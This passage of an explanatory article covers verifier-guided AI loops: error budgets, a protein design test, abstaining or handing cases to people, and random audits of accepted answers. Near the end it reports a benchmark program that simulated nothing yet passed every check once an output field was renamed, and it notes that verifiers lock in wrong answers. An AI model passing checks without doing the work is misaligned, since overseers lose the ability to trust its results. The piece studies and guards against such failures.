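Hegazy and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial search in which high scores became steadily less reliable over 50 rounds. With a budget of 10%, an average of 8.2% of accepted proposals were wrong at the stopping point, counting runs that accepted nothing as zero.

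The larger test used protein design. Two generators, RFdiffusion and Proteina, proposed protein structures that had to contain a prescribed fragment. In each of 30 rounds, the generator made eight structures, and another model generated eight amino-acid sequences for each. The verifier, based on the structure-prediction model ESMFold, scored all 64 combinations. Half of the next round's structures started from an intermediate state of the highest-scoring structure, so the verifier's scores guided the search. AlphaFold 3, which takes more compute than the verifier, supplied the labels afterwards.

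The researchers collected 300 runs per generator. They tested each run in turn, using 199 of the others to calculate e-values and 100 to choose the multiplier. The observed share of wrong designs rose as the budget increased from 5% to 20%, but stayed similar whether the rule stopped after one, five or ten accepted designs. The rule also returned more designs when the budget or the target number of accepted designs was higher.

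These trends show that the budget controls how cautious the loop is, but the error rate could rise with the budget and still exceed it. The labels came from another prediction model, AlphaFold 3, so a design it wrongly approved would count as right. The test runs also used the same ten types of task as the past runs, which made the method's main assumption easier to satisfy than it would be in a changing product.

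### Withholding an answer or asking a person

A loop that is allowed to abstain can return no answer instead of guessing. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −*c*, and no answer is worth 0, the loop should return an answer only when the probability that it is right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). When *c* is 4, that threshold is 80%. The $40 answer in the earlier example had an estimated probability of 81%, so the loop would still have returned it. Abstaining helps only when the estimated probability is reliable.

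The results of Stroebl and colleagues support abstaining when errors do serious harm. The case is also strong for withholding the last candidate when a loop reaches its limit and the verifier has accepted nothing. In the earlier self-localization study, most answers that were right at first had become wrong by that point, so the final revision was a poor choice to return. The first answer would often have been better, but the verifier had rejected it too.

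Passing a case to a person can recover some of the tasks that abstention leaves unfinished, if the person has time and better evidence. But in the experiment by Suresh Babu and Indukuri, a second check replaced many wrong actions with unnecessary requests for clarification. Such requests take up people's time and may make them less careful with the necessary ones.

People need to review some accepted answers as well as the rejected ones, because locked-in errors have already passed the verifier. One option is to refer a case to them when its accepted answer disagrees with a fresh one, but this will miss errors that the actor and verifier share.

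### Auditing accepted answers

Dastidar's spreadsheet test shows why auditing only rejected answers can be misleading. All eight spreadsheets that the verifier rejected were wrong, so someone who examined only those would conclude that its verdicts were perfect. But it had also accepted 32 wrong spreadsheets, which no number of extra checks on the rejected ones would have revealed.

In a random sample of 50 from the 389 accepted spreadsheets, an auditor would expect to find about four wrong ones, and the chance of finding none is about 1%. Rarer errors need a larger sample. If 2% of accepted answers are wrong, a sample of 50 misses them all 36% of the time, and a sample of 200 does so about 2% of the time. Even if all 200 sampled answers are right, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level.

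An audit has to sample answers at random because the most important errors may look just like right answers. Selecting answers with low confidence or split votes will tend to miss errors that the actor and verifier share. The auditor also needs evidence that the verifier didn't have, such as hidden tests, the original documents or a measurement.

To measure lock-in, the auditor should check the actor's first answer as well as the accepted one. If both are wrong, the original error survived the check. If only the accepted answer is wrong, a revision introduced the error. A sample of rejected answers is also useful because it shows how much correct work the verifier rejects. Together, the accepted and rejected samples give an estimate of the verifier's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates.

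The defects in ReviveBench show how easily a false acceptance can escape notice without such an audit. Liu and colleagues now routinely check for standards that are too strict by solving each case with the method its specification prescribes and seeing whether the result meets the threshold. The first time, they found four thresholds that the prescribed methods couldn't meet. That check can't find a standard that is too lenient. The 134-line program that simulated nothing had originally lost marks because of the name of one output field. It passed every check once the researchers changed that name, without changing any of the calculations.
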